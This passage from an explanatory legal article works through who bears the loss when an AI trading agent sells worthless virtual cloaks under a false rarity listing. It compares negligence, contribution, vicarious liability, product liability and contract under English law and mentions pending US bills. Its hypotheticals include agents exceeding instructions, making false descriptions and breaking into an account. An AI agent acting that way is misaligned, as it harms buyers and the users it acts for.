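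The bill would not decide when an agent can bind its user to a contract, or who bears the loss when an agent exceeds its instructions. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a user who asks for a good hotel in New York and gets a far more expensive room than expected. The bill also does not address agents that work through the customer's own browser, as Perplexity's does on Amazon. A duty of loyalty to Ana would not necessarily protect the buyer of the cloak, since a false description may increase her profits, though the audit records might help him more.

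The bill was pending before the Senate Commerce Committee when the firm wrote. If Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027, Warner will have to reintroduce it. A separate House bill would have NIST, the federal standards agency, write standards for identifying agents and the people behind them, according to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026). The standards would be voluntary for most organisations.

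### Who pays for Ana's £10,000 sale

Suppose English law applies and Ana's agent sells a set of cloaks to Ben, a collector, for £10,000. The agent's listing describes the cloaks as rare, but they are common and practically worthless, so Ben loses the whole sum. Ana had set no limits on the agent and had ignored a complaint about an earlier listing. The developer sells the agent for trading in virtual worlds, and its software adds a badge to show buyers that it has checked each item's rarity. The developer's own tests had shown that the check often fails. Ben could have looked up the cloaks in the operator's free catalogue but didn't bother.

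Courts are reluctant to compensate purely financial losses in negligence, but Ben can overcome this by showing that a defendant took responsibility for the accuracy of what he read. The listing appeared under Ana's account name and carried the developer's badge, so he can argue that both did. Assume that the judge agrees and finds that Ana, the developer and Ben were all careless.

Under the Law Reform (Contributory Negligence) Act 1945, the judge reduces Ben's damages by a fair share for his own fault. Judges decide that share by considering how blameworthy each person was and how much each contributed to the loss, without a set formula. If the judge puts Ben's share at 20%, Ben can recover £8,000.

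Ben may collect the full £8,000 from either defendant. The Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978 then lets the one who paid claim a fair share from the other. Suppose the judge considers the developer responsible for 50% of the original £10,000 loss, because it knew the check was unreliable, and Ana for 30%. The developer's share is £5,000 and Ana's is £3,000. If Ana pays Ben the full amount, she can claim £5,000 from the developer. If the developer is bankrupt, she bears that £5,000 as well, but Ben still gets his £8,000.

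Without the badge, the developer would have told Ben nothing and would probably owe him no duty. Ana would then have to pay the £8,000 alone, assuming Ben's share stayed at 20%. She could not use the 1978 Act, which applies only between people liable for the same damage. She could still sue the developer under her subscription contract, but its terms may limit her claim to a few months' fees.

Ben recovers nothing through vicarious liability if the Taskforce is right. If a court instead accepted Diamantis's analogy, and Ana were a trading firm, the firm would owe Ben £8,000 even if its managers had been careful. An employer can in theory recover that money from a careless employee, but the firm could not recover it from the agent, which has no money.

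Ben also cannot recover his loss through product liability. In England the agent is probably not a product, and the European directive does not cover his kind of loss. If the agent had instead wiped his family photographs and he had spent £10,000 recovering them, the developer would owe him the full sum under the directive, provided the agent was defective and Ben was not at fault. The developer could not reduce his damages by blaming Ana, though it might be able to claim part of the money from her afterwards.

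| Route for the cloak sale | Ana pays | Developer pays | Ben bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence, with the badge | £3,000 | £5,000 | £2,000 |
| Negligence, without the badge | £8,000 | £0 | £2,000 |
| Vicarious liability, on the Taskforce's view | £0 | £0 | £10,000 |
| Vicarious liability, if a firm's agent counts as its employee | £8,000 (as a firm) | £0 | £2,000 |
| Product liability, in England or under the EU directive | £0 | £0 | £10,000 |

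A California jury could divide the fault similarly, but under AB 316 neither defendant could avoid liability by arguing that the agent had acted autonomously.

Ben bought the cloaks from Ana, so his best claim is for breach of contract, which does not depend on any of these theories. If the cloaks' rarity was a term of the sale, she broke the contract even if she was careful. English courts do not normally reduce damages for the buyer's carelessness when the seller has broken a promise of this kind, so she would owe him the full £10,000. A player whose account her agent had broken into would have no contract with her and would have to rely on one of the other routes.
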